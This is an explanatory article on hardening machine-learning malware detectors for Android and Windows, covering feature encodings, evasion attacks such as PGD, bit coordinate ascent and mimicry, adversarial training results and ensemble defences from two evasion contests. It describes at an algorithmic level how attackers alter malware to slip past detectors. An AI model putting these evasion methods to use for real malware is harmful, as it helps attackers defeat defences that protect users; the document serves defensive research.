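# Training malware detectors against several attacks at once: mixtures of attacks, ensembles and adversarial-input detectors for Android and Windows

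## How malware detectors are attacked and how adversarial training works

Malware is software that harms the users of a device or spies on them, and a malware detector classifies files as malicious or benign. Many detectors now use machine learning. Their developers train a model, often a neural network, on thousands of labeled programs so that it can predict the label of a new one. An attacker can take a malicious program that the detector catches and change parts that its harmful function does not need, often getting the detector to classify the new version as benign. This is called an evasion attack. It happens after training, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

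One common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer applies an attack to the malware in the training set, labels the results as malicious and also trains the detector on them. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of how to evade and harden malware detectors, counts it among the few defences that have consistently shown robustness in experiments. Choosing the attack is difficult because a detector hardened against one may still fail against another, so researchers have trained detectors on several attacks together.

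### From program to vector

A neural network takes numbers as input, so the developer first has to turn every program into a fixed-length list of numbers. Much Android research uses the scheme introduced in *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), which inspects an app without running it and collects eight sets of text strings. Four sets come from the manifest, a file in which every app declares what it needs: the hardware it requests, the permissions it requests, the names of its components (screens and background services, for example) and the system messages it listens for. The other four come from the compiled code: calls to restricted system functions, the permissions the app actually uses, calls common in malware, and network addresses.

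Every string in the collection gets its own position in a vector. An app has a 1 at that position if it contains the string and a 0 if it does not. In Arp and colleagues' example, an app that sends text messages to premium numbers has a 1 for telephony hardware and a 1 for the permission to send messages, but a 0 for the permission to delete other apps. Their collection produced about 545,000 positions, nearly all zero for any single app. The scheme is still in use. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a robustness competition that uses Drebin features, with 1,461,078 positions. Studies with neural networks usually keep far fewer. In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, Li and Li (2020) kept the 10,000 most frequent strings, of which 8,619 are component names and 247 are requested permissions.

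Windows programs can be represented similarly, by the operating system functions they call. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, found 22,761 different calls in their collection of programs and assigned each one a position in a vector. The vector records which functions a program calls, but not how often or in what order.

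The feature space is the set of all such vectors. The problem space is the set of program files, which must still run after an attacker changes them.

### What an attacker can change

In the feature space, an attack flips entries in a program's vector. Changing a 0 to a 1 means adding something to the program, such as a permission it never uses or code that never runs. Changing a 1 to a 0 means removing or hiding something, which is riskier because the malware may depend on it. Al-Dujaili and colleagues therefore allowed only additions. In their example with three features, a malicious program with the vector (1, 0, 0) has four permitted versions: itself, (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). A program with the vector (0, 1, 1) has only two. In general, a vector with *m* entries, *k* of them ones, has 2^(*m* − *k*) permitted versions. With 22,761 entries, there are too many to try them all.

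Li and Li let the Android attacker make more changes. The attacker can rename components and disguise some system calls and network addresses so that inspecting the code no longer reveals them. The attacker can also request more permissions and hardware but cannot remove existing requests, since the malware would stop working without them. The entries for permissions the malware actually uses cannot be changed directly, because they depend on the permissions requested and the calls made.

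The usual model of these limits is a box constraint. For each entry it sets a lower bound and an upper bound, and the changed vector $x'$ must stay between them:

$$\underline{u}_i \le x'_i \le \overline{u}_i \quad \text{for every entry } i.$$

An entry that the attacker can switch freely has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. A permission that the malware needs has 1 as both its lower and upper bound. The box doesn't limit how many entries the attacker can change, whereas in research on images, attackers usually keep changes too small for a person to notice. The competition in *DeepTrust* adds a limit of 100 changed entries.

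### Why a changed vector may match no working program

The box treats every entry as independent of the rest, but in real programs the entries depend on one another. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) worked out the consequences in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Let $\varphi$ be the function that turns a program $z$ into its vector $x$. For software, $\varphi$ generally has no inverse, so no formula leads from a changed vector back to a program. It also has no derivative, so an attacker can use the gradient (the direction in which the detector's error grows fastest) to find a better vector, but not to change the program directly. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors that read sequences of system calls, also notes that some points in feature space correspond to no valid program.

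Suppose that an attacker wants to change $x$ by $\delta$ and adds code for that purpose. The new code needs parameters and other pieces of software, and these switch on further entries. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features and write them as $\eta$, so that the changed program $z'$ has the vector

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta.$$

Side-effect features do not follow a gradient, and they can raise or lower the detector's score. The changed program must also keep its function, look plausible to a human analyst and survive routine clean-up such as dead-code removal, none of which a feature vector represents.

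The same paper derives two theorems from this. A working evasive program can exist only if an evasive vector exists within the feature-space constraints. The converse holds if the attacker can also turn every permitted change of the vector into a program, which is rarely the case. The first theorem implies that a detector that withstood every vector within the constraints would also withstand every real program, as long as the constraints cover everything that real attackers can do. Training does not fully achieve this because it can only search those vectors approximately.

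Because of the second theorem, successful attacks on vectors may overstate the danger. Li and Li checked ten of their changed apps in an emulator. Two would not run even in their original form. Of the remaining eight, three ran, two could be installed but then failed, and three could not be installed at all. Eight apps are too few for a reliable rate, but the result raises doubts about the other 790 in their sample. The threat is still practical. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted working pieces of benign apps into malware, in minutes per app on average, and evaded both the Drebin classifier and a hardened version of it.

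### The min-max objective

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training procedure. In the notation of Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\,F(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\beta \max_{x'\in[\underline{u},\,\overline{u}]} F(\theta,x',1)\Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters of the network, $D$ for the training set, $x$ for the vector of a program and $y$ for its label, 0 for benign and 1 for malicious. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training set. $F$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. With the common cross-entropy loss, the loss on a malicious program is about 0.1 if the network gives it a 90% probability of being malicious, and about 2.3 if the network gives it 10%. The vector $x'$ is an attacked version of $x$. It must lie in the box and consist of zeros and ones. Its label is always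 1 because only malware goes through the attack; developers of benign software have no reason to want it flagged. The factor $\beta$, zero or larger, sets the weight of attacked samples against original ones. Li and colleagues chose a $\beta$ of 0.01 in one experiment because larger values reduced accuracy on unattacked programs too much.

The max inside the brackets is the inner maximization, the search for the change that raises the loss most. The min in front is the outer minimization, which adjusts the parameters. In practice, training alternates between the two. Al-Dujaili and colleagues took 16 programs at a time, ran 50 attack steps on each malicious one against the current network, replaced it with the attacked version, and then updated the parameters once. Their objective has no separate term for unchanged malware, although the search may return the original vector if it finds no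 change that raises the loss. Most of the extra computing time goes into the 50 attack steps.

The theory behind this procedure assumes that the inner search finds a true maximum. Under certain smoothness conditions, an update computed there also lowers the worst-case loss. But a neural network's loss has many local peaks, and finding the best change among vectors of zeros and ones is computationally intractable in general. Every practical attack therefore only approximates the maximum, and different attacks stop at different peaks.

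### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from minimization; the attacker climbs the loss.) The attack starts from a change $\delta$ of zero and repeats the step

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\, e_p\big),$$

in which $t$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, $e_p$ is a direction computed from the gradient of the loss, and Proj moves any entry that has left the box back to its nearest bound. The direction depends on how the attacker measures the length of a step. The ℓ1 form puts the whole step into the entry with the largest gradient, ignoring signs. The ℓ2 form divides the gradient by its ordinary Euclidean length. In the ℓ∞ form only the signs of the gradient count, so all entries move by the same amount.

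For example, a malicious app might have five features and the vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The first feature is a permission the app needs, the second is a system call the attacker can disguise, and the other three are features the attacker can add. The lower bounds are therefore (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the upper bounds are (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Suppose the gradient of the loss is (−0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1), which has a Euclidean length of 0.4. A negative value means that lowering the entry raises the loss.

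| Form | Step size | Direction | Vector after one step and projection | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | (−0.5, −0.25, 0.75, 0.25, −0.25) | (1, 0.875, 0.375, 0.125, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| ℓ∞ | 0.02 | (−1, −1, 1, 1, −1) | (1, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |

Projection keeps the first entry at 1, because the permission has to stay, and the fifth at 0, because it cannot go lower. The ℓ1 step adds one whole feature. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps leave fractions, but a program either has a feature or lacks it, so the attack rounds each entry to the nearest whole number at the end. Rounding after a single step undoes the change. A real attack recomputes the gradient at every step, but if the gradient stayed the same, two ℓ2 steps would bring the third entry to 0.75, and rounding would add that feature. After 26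 ℓ∞ steps, the rounded vector would be (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), with one feature hidden and two added.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues also tried random rounding, which draws a separate threshold between 0 and 1 for each entry. An entry of 0.375 becomes 1 with 37.5% probability, so the same search can end at different vectors on different runs.

Attacks on real detectors differ widely in how many features they change. Against the unhardened network of Li and Li, an attack that perturbs one feature at a time made 4.48 changes per sample on average, while the ℓ∞ form of PGD made about 2,773. Training on only one of these attacks exposes a network to few examples like those the other produces.

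### What attackers know, and two attacks that imitate benign programs

PGD needs the network's gradient, so the attacker must have access to the network itself. An attacker with this access and full knowledge of any defence is a white-box attacker. Researchers usually test against white-box attackers, on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. A black-box attacker gets only the predicted labels. Grey-box attackers fall in between, and the definition varies between studies. Li and Li use the term for attackers who know the training data, the features and the learning algorithm but not the defence or the learned parameters. Li and colleagues also use it for an attacker who knows the malware detector but is unaware that a second model guards it. An attacker without access to the network can still train a substitute and attack that, hoping that the modified malware also fools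 the original network.

A mimicry attack doesn't use gradients. The attacker picks a benign program to imitate and changes the malware's vector to resemble that program's vector as closely as the box allows. If the benign vector is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), the app in the example would become (1, 0, 1, 0, 1), because its first entry is fixed at 1. The attacker repeats this with other benign programs and keeps a version that evades the detector. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes the attack with 30 benign programs per malicious file, a setting marked "×30" in later results.

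GDKDE (gradient descent with kernel density estimation) combines imitation with gradients. Kernel density estimation measures how crowded a region is by adding up a contribution from every known benign sample, with nearby samples counting most. At each step, the attack follows both the gradient that makes the detector err and the gradient that leads towards regions crowded with benign samples. Plain PGD may end at a vector unlike any real program, which the second gradient makes less likely. Li and Li suspect that both imitation attacks are so hard to stop because they make malware distributed like benign software. A model that learns from the features then has little left to separate the two except the entries that the attacker cannot change.

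### How the studies measure success

The false-negative rate is the share of malicious programs that the detector passes as benign. The false-positive rate is the share of benign programs that it flags as malicious. F1 combines both kinds of error in one figure,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where *TP* is the number of malicious programs caught, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of malicious programs missed. It reacts strongly to false alarms when benign programs are in the majority, as they are in the Drebin data of Li and colleagues, with 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps. Imagine a test set of 1,000 malicious and 8,000 benign apps and a detector that misses 20 of the malicious ones. If its false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 4%, plain accuracy falls from 99.3% to 96.2%, but F1 drops from 97% to 85%.

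"Accuracy under attack" is the share of attacked malicious apps that a detector still catches. Li and Li measured it on 800 malicious apps drawn at random, while Al-Dujaili and colleagues reported its complement, the evasion rate. Neither figure involves benign programs, so a useless detector that flags everything would score 100% accuracy under every attack. High accuracy under attack therefore means little without the false-positive rate, and the competition in *DeepTrust* excludes from its robustness test any detector that flags more than 1% of benign apps.

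## The gaps left by training against one attack: the 2018 Windows study

Al-Dujaili and colleagues measured how well Windows malware detectors trained against one attack withstand others. They trained the same network several times, each with a different attack as the inner maximization, and then ran every attack against every network.

### The data and the network

The researchers collected 34,995 malicious programs from VirusShare, an online repository of malware, and 19,696 benign programs from download sites. They labeled them with VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus products. A program counted as benign only if no product flagged it, and as malicious only if more than half did. This prevents most wrong labels, but it also removes doubtful programs, which are probably the hardest to classify.

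The dataset had 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign programs, with 60% used for training, 20% for choosing the final parameters and 20% (3,800 of each kind) for testing. The features were the 22,761 system calls, and attackers could only add calls. The network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons each and trained for 150 passes through the data.

### Four attacks for training, and an older one for comparison

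All four attacks take 50 steps guided by the gradient. Two of them, dFGSM and rFGSM, are versions of ℓ∞ PGD with a step size of 0.02. At the end, dFGSM rounds every entry with the same fixed threshold, while rFGSM rounds randomly.

The other two methods use only binary vectors. At each step, bit gradient ascent (BGA) switches on every absent feature whose gradient entry is at least the Euclidean length of the gradient divided by √*m*, where *m* is the number of features. This threshold is the root mean square of the gradient's entries, so the rule picks the features that contribute at least an average share of the gradient's length. Bit coordinate ascent (BCA) switches on only the absent feature with the largest gradient entry, so it adds at most 50 features in 50 steps. Both methods keep the vector with the highest loss they encounter.

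For comparison, Al-Dujaili and colleagues added an attack that Kathrin Grosse and colleagues published in 2017, which picks changes that raise the network's output for "benign" without using the loss. They also trained one network on this attack and another on unchanged programs only, bringing the total to six.

### Every network against every attack

The table gives the evasion rates in percent. Each row is a network and each column an attack.

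| Trained on | Unchanged malware | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

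Training on an attack worked very well against that same attack. The network trained on dFGSM missed 6.4% of the malware whether or not dFGSM had changed it. Each of the other networks also missed little more under the attack it was trained on than it did without an attack.

The networks did much worse against attacks they had not been trained on. The one trained on BCA missed between 91.8% and 99.5% of malware under the other four attacks, hardly better than no defence. The one trained on dFGSM missed 99.2% under the Grosse attack. It also missed 21.1% under rFGSM, which differs from dFGSM only in the rounding, and 27.4% under BCA, which had been by far the weakest attack on the undefended network. Training on BCA gave almost no protection against BGA, although training on BGA helped against BCA.

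The network trained on rFGSM did best overall. It missed at most 7.0% of the malware under the four gradient attacks that Al-Dujaili and colleagues had designed for training, but 35.0% under the Grosse attack. The network trained on the Grosse attack missed less than half as much under that attack, so the researchers are generous in describing the rFGSM network as the only one that does not perform poorly against any attack. They trained only one network per attack, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

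Adversarial training lowered accuracy only slightly on unattacked programs, but it changed the mix of errors. The undefended network was right 91.9% of the time and flagged 8.2% of benign programs. The rFGSM network was right 91.3% of the time and flagged 11.8%, or about 137 more false alarms on the 3,800 benign test programs. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that the attack makes malware vectors resemble benign ones, so a network trained to flag the altered malware also flags some benign programs. Part of the rFGSM network's advantage may therefore come from flagging more programs of every kind. The BGA network had no extra false alarms. Apart from the network trained on the Grosse attack, which flagged 4.3% of benign programs, all of these networks had false-alarm rates at least eight times the 1% limit of the competition in *DeepTrust*.

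### Why training on one attack leaves gaps

The robustness in these results falls short of what the min-max objective is meant to provide. Al-Dujaili and colleagues took the objective from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which points out that a network with a small loss under every allowed change is safe from every allowed attack, whatever its method. But this holds only if the loss is small everywhere in the allowed region, and the highest loss that an attack finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum, as *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes. Training lowers the loss at the vectors that the attack returns, and the loss at other vectors falls only as far as the network generalizes.

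The example is again the malicious program with the vector (1, 0, 0). Suppose the developer trains the network with a one-step version of BCA, which adds one feature. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Version of the malware | Can the training attack return it? | Probability of "malicious" before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | yes | 95% | 96% |
| (1, 1, 0) | yes | 20% | 93% |
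| (1, 0, 1) | yes | 35% | 91% |
| (1, 1, 1) | no | 10% | 30% |

At first the attack returns (1, 1, 0), where the network's error is larger than at (1, 0, 1). After training corrects that error, the attack returns (1, 0, 1), and training corrects the error there too. The attack can never return (1, 1, 1), so no training example labels that vector malicious. Its score rises a little because it resembles the corrected vectors, but if the training set contains benign programs with the vector (0, 1, 1), which differs from (1, 1, 1) in one entry, they keep the score low. The finished network detects everything its own attack can produce, so its evasion rate in that test is 0%, but an attack that adds two features at once still evades it.

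In the real study the attacks took 50 steps, but the region was vastly larger. Each malicious program went through the attack once per pass, so training could include at most 150 attacked versions of it, out of the 2^(*m* − *k*) that the add-only rule permits. The actual number was far lower. Al-Dujaili and colleagues estimated that, for every original malicious program, training included 1.0 different malicious vectors with BCA, 1.6 with the Grosse attack, 2.6 with dFGSM, 3.5 with BGA and 4.0 with rFGSM. The figure for training without an attack was also 1.0.

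The networks whose training covered more vectors were evaded less often, which fits the explanation. Averaged over the five attacks, the evasion rates are 79.5% for the BCA network, 41.2% for the Grosse network, 32.3% for dFGSM, 28.9% for BGA and 12.1% for rFGSM. However, this pattern is only a correlation across five networks, and the vector count doesn't show where in the region the vectors lie.

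The same group followed up with *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware* (Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues, 2018), which presents two-dimensional maps of how each network classifies its training programs and their attacked versions. On the rFGSM network's map, only one attacked version lay close to the boundary between malicious and benign, compared with about three for BGA and about seven for dFGSM. On the BCA network's map, attacked versions lay well inside the benign area. Reducing 22,761 dimensions to two loses a great deal of information, so the maps illustrate the ranking more than they explain it.

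The same paper reports that rFGSM did raise the loss of the network trained on it, but too little for the changes to survive rounding, so the attack ended where it had started. The low evasion rate in the table may therefore partly reflect a search that got stuck, and it does not prove that there are no evasive vectors near the malware.

In the Windows study, the network trained on dFGSM, which is PGD with rounding at the end, failed almost completely against the Grosse attack, which also uses gradients. Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that, for images, a network trained against PGD would withstand all attacks that use only gradients. They had restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the many separate peaks had very similar losses, which led them to conjecture that no such attack would do much better than PGD. The Windows results do not support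 extending this reasoning to binary features.

Rounding is a likely reason for the difference, since attacks on images don't need it. PGD may reach a fractional vector with a high loss that rounds to a vector with a low one. With images too, networks trained on a weak search such as FGSM, which takes a single large step, can suddenly drop to about 0% robustness against PGD. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting.

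### A better search finds wider gaps

If the rFGSM network did well partly because the attacks against it were weak, a stronger search should reveal that. Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search*, using the same 22,761 features and the same add-only rule. Two of the 2018 researchers, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, co-wrote the paper. The team criticised the older attacks because rounding can spoil a good fractional solution and because adding one feature at a time is slow. Reaching a peak sometimes takes hundreds of additions, but BCA stops at 50.

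Verwer and colleagues' search changes several entries at once, choosing those with the largest gradients. It doubles the number of entries it changes after a step that raises the loss and halves it after one that does not. One variant adds random jumps, and another restarts from points modelled on benign programs. They trained new networks on rFGSM and BGA and ran the three variants against them. The rFGSM network missed 8.0% of the malware under rFGSM but between 42.4% and 63.6% under the new searches. The BGA network missed between 53.8% and 90.8% under the new searches. The 2018 winner therefore had much larger gaps than the original table shows, even within the changes its training had allowed.

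This result also complicates the case for combining attacks. When Verwer and colleagues trained a network on the variant with random jumps alone, it missed at most 16.0% under any of the three variants or rFGSM. Training against a single attack that searches well may close gaps that training against a weaker one leaves. The evidence is limited, however, because three of those four test attacks belong to the same family as the training attack.

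### What the study leaves open, and what counts as a gap

Al-Dujaili and colleagues did not train any network on several attacks together, although Mądry and colleagues had already described training against multiple adversaries as a more exhaustive approximation of the inner maximization. They also did not test mimicry attacks. Their add-only rule excludes every attack that removes or disguises a feature, and in 2020 Verwer and colleagues still listed the removal or replacement of system calls for further study. They measured evasion rates on modified feature vectors and did not check that matching programs would run. Li and Li later tested networks on Android and allowed some removals. Their network trained against rFGSM did clearly worse than those trained against a mixture of attacks.

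From here on, a *gap* means that a detector trained on one or more attacks misses clearly more malware under another attack available to the same attacker than under the training attacks. Its size is the difference between the two evasion rates. The BCA network has a gap of 91.6 percentage points towards dFGSM (99.5 minus 7.9), and the rFGSM network has one of 29.1 points towards the Grosse attack. A gap can arise because the search used in training missed some permitted vectors, as in the 2018 table, or because the second attack makes changes that the training attack was not allowed to make. A better search helps only in the first case, and in the second the developer has to widen the set of changes allowed in training.

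Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found similar gaps between different kinds of change in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*. They studied a detector that converts Windows programs into images and adapts every month to new malware. They attacked it with PGD, which shifts all pixels slightly, and MalGuise, which alters the program file while keeping its function. Training on MalGuise cut that attack's success from 13% to between 3% and 5%, but PGD still succeeded every time. Training on PGD did not reliably help against MalGuise. The size of the permitted change also mattered. One version of the detector, trained on small pixel shifts and set to flag 2% of benign programs, let through 70% of the malware when the shifts were four times as large. The same version trained on the larger shifts let through 9%. The failure of PGD training against MalGuise is more worrying in practice,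 because MalGuise produces actual program files, while an image with every pixel shifted may not correspond to any working program.

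## Ensembles built for two Windows evasion contests

Al-Dujaili and colleagues chose both the attacks they trained on and the attacks they tested. The developer of a real detector cannot choose which attacks it will face, because attackers pick their methods after the detector is finished. Two Windows malware contests recreated this situation by having each team build a defence before learning how it fared against other people's attacks. Both winning teams combined several models.

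### The 2019 challenge

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, set the first contest for AICS 2019, a workshop on artificial intelligence for cyber security. The University of Texas at San Antonio, whose professor Shouhuai Xu led the winning team, reported that over 300 participants tried to download and classify the data (UTSA, 2019). Each team had one week with the test set.

The teams had to sort malicious programs into viruses, worms, trojans, adware and packed malware (malware whose code is compressed or encrypted), rather than tell malicious programs from harmless ones. The organisers had run every program and recorded its system calls. The 106,428 features were counts of single calls and of sequences of two or three calls. The calls had numbers instead of names, so the teams could not work out which ones a program needed to function. None of the 12,536 training programs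 had been attacked. Some of the 3,133 test programs had, but the teams did not know which ones, which attack methods were used or which changes the attacker had allowed.

The organisers computed the macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five types, once for the attacked programs and once for the others. A team's score was the harmonic mean of these two values $a_1$ and $a_2$, $2a_1a_2/(a_1+a_2)$. This mean lies closer to the lower value, so a team could not win by ignoring the attacks.

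### The six principles of the winning framework

Li, Li and colleagues set out six principles in *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (2018), before they knew their score. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) added the results and a long series of tests on Android. Two members of the team wrote *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, which describes a later ensemble trained against a mixture of attacks.

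The first principle is to learn as much as possible about the attacker. In the first version of the test set, some features had negative values. These features were counts, which cannot be negative, so the values would have revealed attacked programs, and the organisers issued a revised set without them. The team then found that training and test programs had a similar average number of nonzero features, which suggested that the attacks had changed few features per program.

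The second principle is to prepare for white-box attackers even if the real ones will know less. Suppose that an attacker finds a change $\hat\delta$ on a substitute network, and that no permitted change is larger than $\eta$. The effect on the loss of the real network $\mathbf{F}$ then has an upper limit:

$$|\Delta L| \;\le\; \eta \sup_{\|\delta\|\le\eta} \big\|\nabla L(\mathbf{F}(x+\delta),y)\big\|_{*}.$$

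The right-hand side contains the real network's steepest gradient over all the inputs the attacker can reach. (The star marks the dual norm, which measures gradients in the way that matches the chosen measure of changes.) The substitute network does not appear there, so a grey-box attacker cannot do more damage than the best white-box attacker with the same permitted changes. But the argument requires the developer to know which changes are permitted, and the contest teams did not know this.

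The third principle is to use an ensemble, because no single network is likely to withstand every attack. Each network outputs a probability for every class, and the ensemble averages these probabilities with equal weights. To make the networks differ, each can be trained on a random subset of the features.

Binarization, the fourth, turns every count into a 1 if it reaches a threshold and a 0 otherwise. If the threshold for some call is 3, an attacker who raises its count from 5 to 50 doesn't change the feature. The Drebin vectors already contain only zeros and ones, so this step doesn't change them.

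The fifth principle is adversarial training. For the inner maximization, the team used PGD with steps from Adam, an optimizer that adapts the size of each step. The search can start several times from random points near the original program, but it uses the same attack each time rather than a mixture, and the result with the highest loss goes into training. When the permitted changes are unknown, the framework uses what the team calls adversarial regularization, which trains on slightly changed vectors whether or not a working program could have them.

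The last principle is to make the network respond to what the malware does and not to the attacker's changes. For this the team used a denoising autoencoder, which has two parts. An encoder turns a vector into an internal representation, and a decoder tries to recover the original vector from it. The team damaged each vector $x$ in two ways, with random noise $\epsilon$ and with an attack that produced $x'$, and trained the autoencoder $ae$ to undo both by minimizing

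$$\|ae(x+\epsilon)-x\|^2+\|ae(x')-x\|^2.$$

The classifier then works from the encoder's representation.

### Tests on Android with known attacks

On the Drebin data, Li and colleagues combined five networks, each with adversarial training and an autoencoder. Based on preliminary tests, they trained every network on all the data and features, so the networks differed in little more than their random starting values. They measured accuracy under attack on 800 malicious apps. For the grey-box attacks, they used a substitute network trained on the same data.

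Under eleven grey-box attacks, the ensemble caught 98.5% of the malware on average. A single network with adversarial training alone caught 96.9%, so the ensemble's other parts could add little. They helped more under the nine white-box attacks. The table gives the accuracy in percent for six of these attacks and the average over all nine.

| White-box attack | No defence | Adversarial training | With autoencoder | Ensemble of five |
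|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with Adam (used in training) | 1.1 | 95.1 | 92.9 | 90.0 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ form | 0.0 | 90.4 | 85.5 | 73.6 |
| PGD, ℓ1 form | 0.0 | 69.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |
| BCA | 0.0 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 91.8 |
| Grosse | 0.0 | 60.8 | 81.1 | 91.8 |
| Mimicry ×10 | 11.6 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 79.8 |
| Average of nine attacks | 1.8 | 81.4 | 86.2 | 89.1 |
| *Benign apps flagged, no attack* | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

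Adversarial training alone left a gap of 34 percentage points between the training attack and the Grosse attack. The Grosse, BCA and ℓ1 attacks change few features, and Li and colleagues think the Adam search seldom produces such examples. The autoencoder and the ensemble closed this gap, but the ensemble caught 73.6% under the ℓ∞ form of PGD, about 12 points less than a single network of the same kind. The researchers suggest that the individual networks withstand that attack poorly, but this does not explain why an ensemble of five did worse than one network.

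The ensemble also flagged nearly eight times as many benign apps as the undefended network, and part of its robustness may come from that. The attack also broke some apps, which would have made them useless to an attacker. The team tried ten attacked apps in an emulator, and three of the eight that originally worked no longer did.

### The score on the hidden attacks

For the contest, the team combined ten networks, each trained on half of the features. All ten used binarization and adversarial regularization, and four also had an autoencoder. The ensemble reached a macro F1 of 88.3% on unattacked programs but only 63.0% on attacked ones. Its combined score of 73.6% was the highest of any team.

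After the organisers had published the correct labels, Li and colleagues measured what the parts contributed. They used five networks without autoencoders this time.

| Defence | Macro F1, unattacked (%) | Macro F1, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 35.0 |
| Binarization | 88.0 | 35.5 |
| Adversarial regularization | 88.0 | 58.9 |
| Both | 87.9 | 59.9 |
| Ensemble of five with both | 88.6 | 63.0 |

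Adversarial regularization accounted for about 24 of the 28 points of improvement. About 3 of those 24 came from oversampling, which repeats training examples of the rarer malware types. The ensemble added about 3 points, and binarization added 1 or less. The autoencoders' contribution to the winning entry is unknown because the second test did not include them.

The five networks classified 76.0% of the attacked programs correctly. The paper's abstract presents this as the winning result, although it comes from the later test. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because one type makes up 69% of the training programs. If the attacked programs had a similar mix, a classifier that always named that type would be right about 69% of the time.

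Li and colleagues compare the 76.0% with the 98.5% from the grey-box tests on Drebin and conclude that a defender should find out as much as possible about the attacks. This is weak evidence, because the two sets of tests also differed in operating system, number of classes, kind of features and attacks. The Drebin tests include a better comparison, because the team also trained a network there with adversarial regularization, as if they did not know which changes were permitted. On the same apps and under the same eleven grey-box attacks, this network caught 69.0% on average, against 96.9% for the network trained with the permitted changes. Under the Grosse attack it caught 11.8%, against 97.0%. The regularized network had also trained on altered benign apps and raised fewer false alarms, so knowledge of the permitted changes was not the only difference, but a gap this large still supports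 the researchers' conclusion.

After about ten training passes through the challenge data, the loss on the attacked test programs began to rise clearly, while the loss on unattacked ones hardly moved until nearly the hundredth pass. The network was memorizing the changes that its own inner search produced, which differed from those the organisers had made. More varied starting points for the search helped up to a point. Without oversampling, the macro F1 under attack rose from 49.9% to 56.2% when random noise altered up to 10% of the features before the search, but fell back to 51.2% when the limit was 20%.

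### Three different kinds of classifier on the same data

The members of the winning ensemble were all neural networks of the same design, so an attack on one was likely to work on the others. In *Securing Malware Cognitive Systems against Adversarial Attacks*, Ji, Bowman and Huang used the challenge's training data to build a system from three different kinds of classifier. The first was a neural network, and the second was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The third represented each program as a graph of its system calls, with a link wherever one call followed another. The system took a weighted average of the three classifiers' probabilities.

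Ji and colleagues did not report a result on the hidden attacks. They made 1,929 attacked examples of their own, aimed at the neural network, whose accuracy fell to 11.8%. The graph classifier still got 66% right, and the three classifiers together got 67.5%. Combining different classifiers therefore prevented a collapse in accuracy, but nearly all of the benefit came from the graph classifier, which the attack had not targeted. The attack was also not entirely new to the system, because the weights had been set partly with attacked examples. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on a tenth of the 1,929 examples, accuracy on the rest rose to 81%, a far larger gain than the vote had added to the graph classifier's result.

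### The 2020 contest and its winner

Attackers in the second contest had to submit real programs, not vectors, and a sandbox (an isolated test machine) checked that the malware still worked. Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI ran the contest in two stages. Defenders submitted complete detectors by July 2020, and the attackers started in August. Only two valid detectors came in, according to the organiser's account in CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*. A third detector, built on the public EMBER dataset of Windows programs, was available to everyone. About 60 people registered, and five got working malware past at least one detector.

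The winning defence was PEberus, which Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020) describe in *Against All Odds*. It combines three kinds of component. The first addresses the semantic gap, the difference between what a detector reads in a file and what the computer does when it runs the file. An attacker can exploit this gap by adding content that never runs but makes the file look benign. The second component is a set of different classification models. The third is a stateful defence, which takes earlier files into account because an attacker who probes a detector usually submits many similar versions of one program. None of the three is adversarial training, so the result is evidence for combining diverse defences but not for training on several attacks.

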